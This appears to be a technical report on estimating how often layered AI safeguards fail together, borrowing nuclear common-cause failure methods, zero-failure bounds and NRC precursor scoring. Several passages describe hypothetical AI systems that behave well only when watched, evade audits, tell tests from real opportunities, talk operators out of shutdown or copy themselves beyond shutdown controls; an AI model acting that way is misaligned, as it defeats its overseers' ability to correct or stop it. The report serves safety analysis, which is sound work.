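# Estimating how far AI safeguards fail together when catastrophes have not occurred

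## What has to be estimated, and why a record without catastrophes says little

A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent, detect, stop or undo harmful behaviour by an AI system. Developers of advanced AI use several at once. They train the system to refuse dangerous requests, run classifiers over its inputs and outputs, have people or other models monitor its actions, and keep the means to switch it off. Engineers call this defence in depth, and nuclear plants and aircraft depend on it too. Developers don't expect any one safeguard to be perfect, but they hope that a catastrophe would require all of them to fail on the same occasion, and that this almost never happens.

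The chance that all the safeguards fail at once depends on whether their failures are related. If two safeguards each fail one time in a hundred, independently, both fail together one time in ten thousand. If they share a blind spot, both may fail together as often as one time in a hundred, which is a hundred times more often. Examining each safeguard separately can't distinguish these cases, because each one fails one time in a hundred in both.

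The direct way to estimate how often all the safeguards fail together is to count the times it has happened, but there have been no AI catastrophes to count. For existential catastrophes such a count will never be possible because, as *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* points out, nobody gets to learn from one, although people do learn from lesser failures and from experiments at lower stakes. Reliability engineers faced a version of this problem decades ago, with systems that had to be so safe that no one could wait for accidents. This report covers their methods for estimating shared failure and how far those methods carry over to AI.

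### Three ways to correct a mistake, and how each fails

Some safeguards, called correction strategies, let people fix a mistake after it has appeared. Three of them matter most for advanced AI.

One safeguard is corrigibility, which *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) describes as staying open to correction, shutdown or modification if the system goes astray. The obvious failure is a system that keeps running after someone presses its shutdown button. But as *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) recounts, Nate Soares and colleagues, who framed the problem in 2015, also wanted a system that does not deceive, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves its programmers' ability to correct it as it evolves. A system can therefore fail to be corrigible before anyone tries to correct it. It might persuade its operators not to press the button or leave a broken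 shutdown mechanism unrepaired, and no log would record either failure as a refusal.

A developer can also scale in stages, checking a system before each increase in its capability or access. This fails if a dangerous system passes a check, if the developer continues despite a warning, or if the steps are so large that a dangerous ability appears and causes harm between checks. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* describes a related procedure for the later phase of training, in which developers audit the model at several points, look for the cause of any warning sign, rewind the training as far as necessary and try again. The essay acknowledges that each round of catching a problem and retraining applies some selection pressure against the audits, so a model that finally passes may have passed because it evades them.

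Another safeguard is deployment that people can reverse. In Anthropic's scheme, the developer keeps monitoring the model during rollout and returns it to diagnosis and retraining if a substantial warning sign appears. Reversal fails if the harm is already beyond repair by the time someone orders the reversal, if copies of the system are running where the developer cannot reach them, or if so many people depend on the system that nobody gives the order.

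All of these strategies depend on somebody noticing that something is wrong. Suppose a system behaves well whenever people are watching it. Nobody asks it to shut down, it passes each staged check, and nobody sees a reason to withdraw it. One cause has then defeated three safeguards, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Anthropic writes of "largely-independent lines of defense" and expects that half a dozen of them could be set up so that no model of roughly human ability could subvert them all, though it grants that this is not guaranteed. It bases this expectation on how hard such evasion would be, not on measured rates of joint failure.

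### Marginal, joint and conditional failure

Putting a number on "failing together" takes a few definitions. A demand is an occasion on which a safeguard is needed: a system that people must shut down, say, or a dangerous model that comes up for release. A safeguard's marginal failure probability is the chance that it fails on a demand, whatever the others do. Write p1 and p2 for the marginals of two safeguards. Their joint failure probability is the chance that both fail on the same demand. The conditional failure probability is the chance that the second fails given that the first has failed, and the three are tied together by simple multiplication:

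joint = p1 × conditional

The two safeguards are independent when the conditional failure probability equals p2, meaning that a failure of the first does not change the probability that the second fails. Only then does the joint probability equal p1 × p2. The conditional probability is the most useful measure of dependence because it directly shows how much the second safeguard helps. As Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) write in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, adding a second safeguard lowers the rate of successful attacks by p1 × (1 − conditional probability). Dependence reduces this gain, but some gain remains as long as the second safeguard catches anything that the first lets through.

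Researchers who test safeguards often report a different measure, the phi correlation. Record 1 for each failure and 0 for each success, and phi is the ordinary correlation between the two columns. The average of the product of the columns is the joint failure probability, so their covariance is joint − p1p2. A column of ones and zeros with average p has standard deviation √(p(1−p)). Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives phi, and rearranging gives

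joint = p1p2 + phi × √(p1(1−p1)p2(1−p2))

This is exact for any two yes-or-no records, whatever the reasons the safeguards fail, as long as both safeguards face the same demands. Alotaibi and Ahmed caution that when safeguards work in sequence, one that alters a request changes what the next one has to judge.

If two safeguards each fail 1 time in 10 and their failures are independent, the probability that both fail is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. With a phi of 0.4, the identity gives 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.046, or 4.6%. The probability that the second safeguard fails once the first has failed is then 46%, compared with 10% under independence.

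The marginals alone determine much less. If each safeguard fails 1 time in 10, the joint probability can be anywhere from 0 to 10%. It cannot be higher because two safeguards cannot both fail more often than the more reliable one does, and it is zero if the failures never coincide. (The lower limit is p1 + p2 − 1 when that is positive, which requires the two failure rates to average more than 50%.)

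| Phi | Joint failure, each safeguard failing 10% of the time | Joint failure, each safeguard failing 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independence) | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.109% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 0.406% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

The same phi raises the joint failure rate by a much larger factor when the safeguards are better. A phi of 0.1 nearly doubles the joint rate for two safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, but multiplies it by about eleven if each fails 1% of the time. In the second case, even a phi of 0.01, which few experiments could distinguish from zero, doubles the joint rate.

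The 10% example is close to what has been seen in practice. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) ran automatic checks on actions proposed by AI agents, 560 of which should have been blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of these. Both missed the same 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent, which gives a phi of about 0.43. A fixed list of pattern-matching rules missed 13.4%, but both the rules and a judge missed only 1.3%, almost exactly what independence predicts. Yang used authored test cases with no attacker adapting to the checks, so these rates would not hold against someone looking for shared gaps.

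Phi is hard to compare across pairs of safeguards because it cannot reach 1 unless both safeguards have the same failure rate. Suppose one safeguard fails 1% of the time and the other 10%, and the first fails only when the second does. Their dependence is as strong as those failure rates allow, yet phi is only 0.30, which a reader could mistake for moderate dependence. The conditional probability that the second safeguard fails when the first does is 100%, which makes the dependence clear.

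### The bound from zero failures

A record with no joint failures is still evidence, and statisticians have a standard way to weigh it. Let q be the unknown joint failure probability, the same on every demand, and suppose that n demands have passed, each unaffected by the others, without a joint failure. The chance of such a clean run is (1−q)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on q is the value at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

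(1−q)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1−q) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small q, ln(1−q) is about −q, so q is about 3/n. After 300 demands without a joint failure, an analyst can be 95% confident that the joint failure probability is below 1%, and after 3,000, below 0.1%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to keep this rule in mind whenever a report gives a complication rate of zero for a sample larger than about 30.

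For the pair in which each safeguard fails 1% of the time, independence predicts a joint failure probability of 0.01%, and a phi of 0.1 predicts about 0.11%. Roughly 2,750 demands without a joint failure (3 divided by the second figure) would rule out a phi of 0.1. The analyst would need 30,000 to confirm that the joint probability is as low as independence predicts.

Even if the safeguards are independent, 30,000 demands will produce three joint failures on average, and the chance of seeing none is only 5%. A developer whose safeguards are exactly as good as hoped would therefore usually not get the clean record needed to show it, and would have to run a longer test and count the few failures in it. Short clean records provide almost no evidence of independence. A run of 500 demands has a 95% chance of being clean under independence and a 58% chance under a phi of 0.1, so a clean run should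 barely change anyone's belief about which is true.

The n in the formula counts demands, and time without an accident is a poor substitute for it. A company might run an AI system for two years without a catastrophe and need its shutdown procedure only four times, or never. For that procedure n is four or zero, even if the system also handled millions of harmless conversations. The number of demands is also hard to know, because nobody records a demand when a dangerous model slips past a check and then happens to do no harm.

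Bounding each safeguard separately and multiplying the limits does not solve the shortage, because the multiplication assumes that the safeguards fail independently, which is what has to be estimated. Two safeguards with 300 clean tests each have upper limits of 1%, and the product is 0.01%, which seems to require only 600 tests instead of 30,000. Even if the safeguards were independent, the product would not be a proper 95% limit, because, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns, combining several such limits makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 5% implies.

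### Why testing cannot demonstrate extreme reliability

Two papers from 1993 worked through this arithmetic for software in aircraft and other settings where a failure could kill people. Regulators or customers asked for failure rates of about one in a billion per hour for such software.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center began with a single program that has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years. A tester running 10,000 copies side by side would still wait 114 years on average to see one failure. Testers could also fix bugs as they turn up and extrapolate from how quickly the failure rate falls, but the last few bugs are so rare that finding them would also take impractically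 long.

Engineers hoped to avoid this problem through redundancy. Several teams write the same program separately, the computer takes a vote among the versions' outputs, and the system fails only if two or more versions are wrong at once. Butler and Finelli considered three versions, each wrong on one input in a million, running once a second. If the versions fail independently, the chance of a system failure in an hour is about one in a hundred million. Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from 0 to about one in a hundred. The claimed reliability therefore depends on assuming independence, which lowers the upper estimate by a factor of a million.

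They showed that testing could not establish that the versions fail independently in a system meant to be this reliable. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so that independence predicts coincident failures at a few in ten billion per hour, while the true rate is one in ten million. A test lasting 100 years would have more than a 90% chance of containing no coincident failure. The engineers would conclude that the versions are independent, and would credit the system with a failure rate several hundred times too low. In the formula for system failure, the probability that two versions fail together is not multiplied by any other small number, so it must itself be as small as the reliability target, and testing it is as hard as testing the whole system. Experiments can therefore refute independence where failures are common enough to observe, but cannot confirm it where failures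 are supposed to be extremely rare.

In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program each ran on a million inputs. Versions failed on the same input so much more often than they would have if their failures were independent that Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. The pattern has reappeared with programs written by AI. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites work by Nogueira and colleagues on 224 programming problems and twelve models, in which a majority vote of five programs achieved less than half of the reliability gain expected from independent failures.

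Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking what a person should believe about a program after it has run without failure. With no prior knowledge and a constant failure rate, a program that has run for t0 hours without failure has a t0/(t0 + t) chance of surviving another t hours. A thousand hours without failure therefore give even odds of another thousand, and even odds of a billion require a billion hours without failure. Prior knowledge changes these odds, but if the tester has only a thousand hours and wants a median time to failure of a million, nearly all of the million has to come from what the tester believed beforehand.

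They also proposed that separately built versions fail together because some inputs are harder than others. When one version fails on an input, that input is more likely to be a hard one, so the next version is more likely to fail on it too, even if the teams never met. The same reasoning applies to AI safeguards, because a well-disguised harmful request is hard for every safeguard that has to see through the disguise.

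How far this applies to AI developers is debatable. Their safeguards fail far more often than once in a billion demands. Testers can measure a joint failure rate of one in a thousand demands, as Yang's experiment shows for cruder safeguards, and can generate demands far faster than real use does. Butler and Finelli calculated that 16 days of testing could show that a system meets their billion-to-one target if it is needed only once a month and can be tested in a tenth of a second. They set such cases aside because real-time control software is different, but an emergency shutdown of an AI system is closer to the case they described.

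In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but said the limit was now whether the test set-up and the procedure for judging answers could be trusted. They also denied ever setting a numerical ceiling on what testing can show, since the ceiling depends on the system and the evidence. With AI, a further difficulty is that the system may be able to tell a test from a real opportunity, an ability Anthropic lists among those a model would need to get past every line of defence. Thirty thousand clean tests of such a system would bound its joint failure probability only in tests. Where the feared outcome is a catastrophe, a joint failure probability of one in ten thousand demands may also be much too high. Under the 3/n rule, bounding it at one in a million takes three million clean demands.

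### What evidence remains

Littlewood and Strigini examined the other sources of confidence that engineers use and found each of them helpful up to a point. One is a good history with similar products. Starting from ignorance, a method that has succeeded n times out of n has a probability of (n+1)/(n+2) of succeeding next time, so ten successes in a row still leave about one chance in twelve of failure, even if the new product resembles the old ones. Mathematical proofs apply to a formal description of a system and may miss what the description leaves out. Models that calculate a system's reliability from that of its parts require an estimate of how the parts fail together. Littlewood and Strigini judged that combining these sources gives a stronger case than any of them alone, but not dramatically stronger.

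That verdict was about rates near one in a billion. AI safeguards fail more often than that, so other evidence can help more, because the question is often whether a second safeguard catches half of what the first misses or nearly all of it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that when an event has not yet occurred, analysts do better to state what they already know and reason from it than to use a cautious 95% limit, which can backfire in a later calculation. What analysts know about joint failure comes mostly from events short of catastrophe, in which some safeguards failed and others held.

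To estimate how far AI safeguards fail together, an analyst can therefore start with records of component failures, which can show how often one cause disables several parts. The beta factor is the share of a component's failures that such causes account for. The analyst can also score near misses as nuclear regulators do, treating a first safeguard's failure as a trial of the second. Other options are to code the AI incidents in which more than one safeguard failed, test safeguards on the same cases, and ask experts whose accuracy has been tested. The analyst can then combine the results with methods such as conservative Bayesian inference and check whether the answer still holds for the next AI system.

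## Estimating shared failures from records of component failures

Nuclear power plants have two or more pumps for most jobs that matter to safety, so that the job still gets done if one fails. Single pumps fail fairly often, but two rarely fail together, and no plant has enough joint failures to estimate how likely they are. Engineers therefore pool records from many plants and calculate what share of failures disabled more than one component. They can do this without an accident, because a pump that fails a routine test gives them a reason to check its partner.

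*CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) covers failures at US commercial plants between 2006 and 2020. It counts about 2,190 independent failures of components to start, open, close or otherwise respond when needed, and 43 common-cause events.

The method dates from the 1980s. *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1988), which Pickard, Lowe, and Garrick wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Electric Power Research Institute, has guidelines for modelling shared failures and analysing the events. The NRC published more guidelines in 1998 (NUREG/CR-5485) and has a database of shared failures going back to 1980. Under the database's coding rules (NUREG/CR-6268), an event counts as a shared failure if two or more components in the same system of one plant fail or deteriorate close together in time, from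 a single cause that could also affect the rest of their group.

The rules exclude failures caused by equipment outside the component. If a loss of electricity stops two pumps, analysts model the power supply separately, so recording a shared pump failure as well would count the event twice. The published figures therefore cover only the dependence that remains after analysts have modelled the obvious connections. An AI developer whose two monitors rely on one logging service should likewise model that service separately.

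### The beta factor and the alpha factors

Suppose a plant has two identical pumps, and each fails on a fraction Q of demands. The beta factor, β, is the share of Q that comes from causes which disable both pumps. Both fail if a shared cause strikes, or if each happens to fail for reasons of its own:

joint = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

If each pump fails 1% of the time and β is 7%, both fail together about 0.079% of the time, with 0.07% from shared causes and about 0.009% from separate failures that coincide. This is about eight times the rate if they failed independently. Once one pump has failed, the chance that the other fails too is 7.9%. β is close to this conditional probability when components are reliable. Halving the failures that each pump suffers alone would lower the joint probability only to 0.072%, because most of it comes from shared causes.

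The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause disables every component in the group, so a third or fourth pump adds almost nothing. The alpha-factor model drops this assumption. In a group of m components, the alpha factor αk is the share of failure events in which exactly k components fail:

αk = nk / (n1 + n2 + … + nm)

Here nk is the number of events that disabled k components. For groups of three, Ma and Kvarfordt give general values of 1.44% for α2 and 0.47% for α3, so one component still works in about three quarters of shared failures.

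For a pair, α2 = n2/(n1 + n2). To get β from the same counts, the analyst has to count failed components instead of events. Each double failure is one event but two failed components, so

β = 2n2 / (n1 + 2n2) = 2α2 / (1 + α2)

This version of β holds when engineers test both pumps at the same time. Many plants stagger their tests, running one pump now and the other some weeks later, and check the partner immediately only if the tested pump fails. Each recorded failure then involves the pump that was due for testing, and β, the share of those failures in which the partner was also down, equals α2. Degonish (2026) points out in *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates* that the NRC's guidelines distinguish between the two schemes. The beta values that Ma and Kvarfordt publish for pairs are the staggered version, α2. Applying them to components that are tested together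 understates β by nearly half.

### Scoring events that are hard to classify

Ma and Kvarfordt counted 405 common-cause events in the database from 1997 to 2020 and classed only 69 as complete, meaning that every component in the group failed outright, at effectively the same time and from a clearly shared cause. In the others, a pump might have been worn but still running, or two valves might have failed weeks apart.

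Analysts deal with this by giving each event an impact vector, which lists the probabilities that it disabled no components, one component, two components and so on. Suppose an inspector finds two pumps vibrating because of the same faulty part, and an analyst judges that each had a one-in-ten chance of failing to finish its job. If those chances are independent, the vector for (none, one, two) is (0.81, 0.18, 0.01). The analyst also estimates how likely it is that the failures had a shared cause, and whether they happened close enough together to count as simultaneous. If two components fail completely and there is a 50% chance of a shared cause, the analyst adds 0.5 to the count of double failures and 1 to the count of single failures, because there is a 50% chance that the two failures were separate.

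Summing the vectors over all events gives the counts for the formulas. For example, a record might contain 38 clear single failures and one clear double failure. In another event, a pump failed to start and an inspector found the same bearing badly worn in its partner, which had not yet been needed. If the analyst gives the partner a 50% chance of failing, the vector is (0, 0.5, 0.5). The totals are 38.5 single and 1.5 double failures, so α2 is 1.5/40, or 0.0375, and β is 3/41.5, or about 0.07.

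| Judgement about the worn pump | Single failures | Double failures | α2 | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It would have worked | 39 | 1 | 0.025 | 0.049 |
| Even odds | 38.5 | 1.5 | 0.0375 | 0.072 |
| It would have failed | 38 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.095 |

A single judgment about one bearing changes β by a factor of about two. If each pump fails 1% of the time, the joint failure probability changes from about 0.06% to 0.10%.

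Chance adds more uncertainty than this. For motor-driven pumps that failed to start, Ma and Kvarfordt had 340 single failures and four common-cause events in fifteen years. After scoring, the four events counted as only about 1.35 failures of both pumps in a pair. Their mean estimate of α2 was 1.1%, with a 90% interval from 0.17% to 2.6%, about a fifteenfold range.

### Published values and where they come from

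The published estimates start from a prior, a general estimate based on all kinds of components, and update it with the record for one kind. The prior for a pair, based on data from 1997 to 2015, carries the same weight as a record of about 23 events containing 0.47 of a double failure. Its mean is 0.47/22.9, or 2.05%. To update it, the analyst adds the observed counts:

mean α2 = (0.47 + n2) / (22.9 + n1 + n2)

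With the counts from the worked example, this gives 1.97/62.9, or 3.1%, instead of the 3.75% that the record gives by itself.

| Type of failure, US plants, 2006–2020 | Single failures | Common-cause events | Published β for a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| All failures to respond on demand | 2,189 | 43 | 1.3% |
| All failures over time, such as stopping while running | 2,105 | 55 | 2.2% |
| Motor-driven pumps failing to start | 340 | 4 | 1.1% |
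| Motor-driven air compressors failing to run | 314 | 1 | 0.4% |
| Main feedwater turbine-driven pumps failing to start | 5 | 0 | 1.7% |

The feedwater pumps had no shared failures, yet their β is four times that of the compressors. Five single failures are too few to shift the prior, so the 1.7% figure mostly reflects other components. An analyst who sees it without the counts could mistake it for a measurement of the pumps.

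Most published values lie between about 0.4% and 5%. The highest, 15.3%, is for extreme environmental conditions clogging the travelling screens that keep debris out of a plant's water intake. The screens stand in the same water, so whatever clogs one is likely to clog the others.

All of these figures have fallen over time. Common-cause events dropped from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about three a year in 2017–2020, and complete ones from five a year to one every two years. The mean of the general prior for a pair fell by about half, from 4.07% with data from 1991–2005 to 2.05% now. Successive updates discarded older events because they no longer described the industry, moving the start of the data from 1985 to 1991, then 1997 and then 2006. In the worked example, the older prior would have given 3.8% instead of 3.1%.

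### Adapting data from other plants

An analyst estimating failures at one plant has to decide which events at other plants are relevant. A pump that jammed because of sand in the river water is weak evidence about a plant that draws clean water. The analyst can leave such an event out, or weight it by the probability that the same failure could occur at the first plant.

The groups may also differ in size. Suppose a shared cause disabled two pumps in a group of three, and the analyst's plant has only two pumps. A random pair from the three would include both failed pumps one time in three and exactly one of them two times in three, so the analyst counts the event as one third of a double failure and two thirds of a single failure. Engineers call this step mapping down, and it requires only counting.

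Mapping up to a larger group requires a guess about whether components that did not exist would have failed. The usual method assumes that each extra component would have failed with some fixed probability. For years the recommended value was 0.85, until the NRC's 2003 update found it very conservative and replaced it with 0.5. The compressor record contains one shared event, which disabled both compressors in a pair. In Ma and Kvarfordt's figures for a group of four, it counts as a quarter of an event that disables two compressors, half of one that disables three, and a quarter of one that disables all four. With the older value, it would have counted as 72% of an event that disables all four.

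Engineers object to this borrowing for several reasons. One is that countries record shared failures differently, which *General Insights from the International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Johanson, Rasmuson and colleagues, 2004) called a serious obstacle to using one another's data. The ICDE project exists partly to remove this obstacle. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International Common-cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project*, it is still the only international effort to collect and analyse large amounts of such data. Contributors follow general coding guidelines, most recently revised in April 2026, and separate guidelines for each type of component. They also report events in which a shared cause impaired components without disabling them.

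Pooling can also hide a plant's own defences. A plant that has already fixed the cause of an event elsewhere can reasonably exclude that event, but if every plant does this, the estimates approach zero while new causes continue to appear. One response is to estimate separate alpha factors for each type of cause, so that a plant with good defences against one type can use a lower estimate for it. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) found that this approach also has problems, because complex events often have no single cause, extrapolating between group sizes is still difficult, and the uncertainties are wide.

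The choice of which plants to include can change the estimate severalfold. Ma and Kvarfordt first estimated α2 at 0.57% for the turbine-driven pumps in auxiliary feedwater systems, which supply emergency cooling water. Their data included about 60 cases of a single pump failing to start and none of pumps failing together. All of those failures came from plants with only one such pump, where a shared failure is impossible, so they were not evidence that pumps rarely fail together. When Ma and Kvarfordt removed these plants, the five that remained had no failures of either kind, and the estimate rose to 2.05%, the value of the prior.

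### Whether AI developers could keep such records

AI developers could make the same mistake by counting every harmful request that their input filter missed, including those sent through a product that has no output filter. The extra misses make shared failure look rarer than it is, because there was no output filter that could also have failed. Only requests that reached both safeguards should count.

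The alpha-factor model also requires groups of similar components. An AI system's safeguards are mostly dissimilar, and may include a model trained to refuse, a classifier, a human reviewer and an off switch. An analyst can still count their failures, but a single β doesn't describe them. Suppose 30 of the 38.5 single failures in the worked example were of safeguard A and 8.5 were of safeguard B. When A fails, B also fails in 1.5 of 31.5 cases, or 4.8%. When B fails, A also fails in 1.5 of 10 cases, or 15%. The pooled β of 7% matches neither rate, and the developer needs to know which one applies to its system.

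Some AI safeguards do come in groups of similar components, such as several copies of one language model that each judge an action. Nothing suggests that these components share failures as rarely as pumps do. The same calculation gives a β of nearly one half for the two judges in Yang's experiment.

Estimating β from nuclear records doesn't require counting demands, because alpha factors compare failures only with other failures. But it does require that people notice double failures as readily as single ones. Nuclear plants achieve this by testing pumps on a schedule, which reveals a broken pump whether or not its partner works. In everyday use of an AI system, double failures are probably harder to notice. When one filter misses a harmful request and the other catches it, the log entry for the catch reveals the miss. When both miss it, the system carries out the request and perhaps nobody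 ever finds out. If the worked example's 1.5 double failures were only a third of the true number, the correct β would be 19%, not 7%.

An AI developer that has stored a harmful request and the version of the filter in use at the time can run that filter on the request again and replace the 50% in the impact vector with a measurement. A plant analyst can't rerun the plant's history to see whether the worn pump would have started. Rerunning works for filters that judge text, but not for a human reviewer who has since heard about the case or for a shutdown that nobody attempted.

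AI systems also change too quickly for records that build up slowly to be useful. The whole US nuclear industry took fifteen years to accumulate four shared failures to start among its motor-driven pumps, and the pumps changed little in that time. A developer may retrain its filters every few months, often because an attacker has found a way past them, and each retraining makes earlier failures less relevant. Unlike pumps, filters also face attackers who look for gaps they share, so a β estimated from ordinary use would be too low for an attack.

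Information about why failures are shared may stay useful longer than the estimates. The NRC's database records both the immediate cause of each event and the coupling factor, the condition that exposed several components to that cause. In the US data for 1997–2020, the most common coupling factor was shared design, followed by shared maintenance. For two AI filters, the coupling factor might be a common base model, common training data or one team that wrote the rules for both. A developer that recorded these factors could learn which pairs of filters tend to fail together, and the pattern might still hold after the filters were replaced.

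A single AI company, like a single nuclear plant, will probably see too few double failures in use to learn much from them, and AI companies have no shared database comparable to the nuclear ones. Public collections of AI incidents mostly contain cases where something went wrong, and usually leave out the single failures that another safeguard caught, so they can't be used to calculate what fraction of failures are shared. ICDE's *Project introduction* (2023) shows that a cooperative arrangement can last. The project has run since 1998 in terms of a few years, and the current term ends in December 2026. ICDE also sorts its documents into three levels of confidentiality, with public reports at one level and password-protected working documents at another. Competing AI companies might accept a similar arrangement, but they would first have to agree on what counts as a classifier failure, which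 is harder to define than a pump's failure to start.

The AI safeguards most like pumps are the mechanisms for stopping a system: commands that shut it down, controls that revoke its access to accounts and tools, and barriers that cut its network connection. Their design can stay the same when the AI model changes. The developer can test them on a schedule, and it is usually obvious whether they worked. If a developer triggers the shutdown command and the access control separately on 50 running copies of a system every week, it has 2,600 paired demands in a year. If the two never fail together, the developer can be 95% confident that their joint failure probability in such tests is below about 0.12%. If they sometimes fail together, it can score the events with impact vectors and estimate β.

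Such tests would reveal expired credentials, faulty configurations and dependence on the same server. They would not reveal what happens under a different type of demand, in which the AI system resists, for instance by copying itself to a machine that neither mechanism controls. Filters that run on every request are the next closest to the nuclear case, provided that the developer checks a random sample of what both filters let through. Training a system to accept correction and checking it before each increase in capability are furthest from the nuclear case, since each new model gives only a few occasions on which they could fail.

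## Scoring near misses as nuclear regulators do

A near miss is an event in which at least one safeguard failed when it was needed but the worst outcome did not follow. AI developers have many near misses and no catastrophes, as the nuclear industry did in the 1970s. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has scored such events at American reactors since 1979. Its analysts take the failures that happened as given and calculate the probability that the remaining safeguards would also have failed, damaging the reactor core. The events are stronger evidence of how often safeguards fail together than the scores are, because analysts have to assume some degree of dependence between safeguards to calculate the scores.

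### Which events the NRC scores

The Accident Sequence Precursor programme grew out of criticism of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 estimate of the risk of reactor accidents. In 1978 a review committee recommended that the NRC apply the study's methods to events at working plants. One reason, Coyne (2024) explains in *An Overview of Current Risk-Informed Decision-Making Research Activities*, was doubt about whether the study had included every way an accident could happen. The next year a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, and the NRC's inquiry also called for systematic study of operating experience.

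Plants have to report certain events to the NRC, and staff at Idaho National Laboratory screen the reports. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out the criteria. An event passes the screening if, for example, the reactor shut down unexpectedly with complications, the plant lost its outside power supply, or part of an emergency cooling system could not work. Screening removes about 85% of reports. Analysts can dismiss many of the others with a rough calculation that uses pessimistic assumptions, and they analyze the rest in detail.

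Analysts score two kinds of case. When an event made the plant need its safeguards, analysts calculate the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance of core damage given that event and the failures that came with it. When staff only found equipment broken, analysts calculate how much the chance of core damage rose while it was broken. The second kind isn't a near miss in the sense used here, because the plant didn't need its safeguards, but the NRC calls both kinds precursors if they score high enough.

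Broken equipment counts as a precursor if it scores at least one in a million (10⁻⁶). An event that made demands on the plant must score at least that much, and at least as much as the plant would for permanently losing its normal means of removing heat. The NRC calls a precursor "important" at 10⁻⁴ and "significant" at 10⁻³, and it includes significant precursors in reports to Congress.

The higher threshold for demands kept a March 2024 event at the Waterford plant in Louisiana from counting as a precursor. A transformer caught fire, the reactor shut down, and part of the plant lost outside power. Analysts scored the event at 6 × 10⁻⁶, below Waterford's own threshold of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵.

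The NRC released the programme's latest yearly report, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026), in June 2026. The previous year's report, Hunter's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), lists 165 event reports, 24 of which went to an analyst, and ten precursors, one of which came from an inspection with no event report. The ten years to 2024 produced 74 precursors, the fewest in any ten-year period of the programme, though the overall rate showed no statistically significant trend. But failures of emergency diesel generators produced 16 precursors in three years, equalling the record. The most recent significant precursor on the NRC's July 2024 list dates from 2002.

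### How analysts calculate a score

Analysts work from an event tree, a diagram that starts with something going wrong and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along its branches, each conditional on what came before it on the path. To score a real event, analysts set the probability of everything that went wrong to 1. Equipment that worked keeps its usual failure probability, because it might have failed. The score is the total probability of the paths that end in core damage.

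On 6 February 1996 a storm cut off outside power to the second reactor at Catawba in South Carolina. Both emergency diesel generators started, but the breaker connecting one of them to the plant failed to close, and operators needed two hours and 25 minutes to close it. The NRC scored the event at 0.002.

A much simplified tree shows how such a number arises. With outside power gone and one generator disconnected, the plant depended on the other generator. Suppose that generator had a 5% chance of failing. The plant would then have had only a steam-driven pump and whatever power the operators could restore in time, and suppose those had a 4% chance of failing to save the core. The score is

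1 × 1 × 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002

The two 1s stand for the power loss and the disconnected generator, which had already happened. The 5% and 4% are invented to match the published score, and the real model has many more branches. If both generators had connected, and each had an independent 5% chance of failing, the same tree would give 0.0001. When a reactor at South Texas lost outside power in 2024 and its emergency generators and feedwater pumps came on, the score was only 4 × 10⁻⁶, though the two plants and their models also differ in other ways.

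For equipment found broken, analysts also need the chance that a demand would have arrived in the meantime. If demands arrive at a rate λ per year and the equipment was broken for T years, then approximately

increase in core damage probability = λ × T × (chance of core damage per demand with the equipment broken − the same chance with it working)

In 2024 a ventilation fault affected a diesel generator at the same Catawba reactor for 274 days, or 0.75 years. If the plant loses outside power 0.03 times a year and the fault adds 0.0002 to the chance that such a loss damages the core, the fault raises the probability of core damage by 0.03 × 0.75 × 0.0002, or 4.5 × 10⁻⁶. The 0.03 and 0.0002 are also invented, but the result falls within the NRC's range for the real event, 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵.

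Analysts also look for failures that overlapped. A generator that fails its monthly test may have been broken since the last test it passed, so they check what else was out of service during that month. The 2002 precursor, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, involved several overlapping faults, each made more serious by the others. The lid of the reactor vessel had corroded, and if it had given way, the plant would have had to pump cooling water from a sump that might have clogged, using pumps that might have failed.

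### The 1977 event at Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977 a false signal at Davis-Besse closed a valve that supplied water to a steam generator. A relief valve on the reactor's cooling system opened and closed nine times and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. The NRC's scoring programme did not exist yet, but the agency later scored the event at 10⁻³.

The Kemeny Commission, which President Carter appointed to investigate Three Mile Island, reported that the operators then cut off the emergency cooling water because they relied on the water level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor. With the relief valve open, that level rose even though the reactor was losing water. The reactor was running at only 9% power, and after about 20 minutes the operators closed a backup valve and stopped the leak. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built the reactor, warned colleagues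 in a memo that fuel damage would have been possible, perhaps probable, at full power. No one passed a clear instruction to the operators of other plants.

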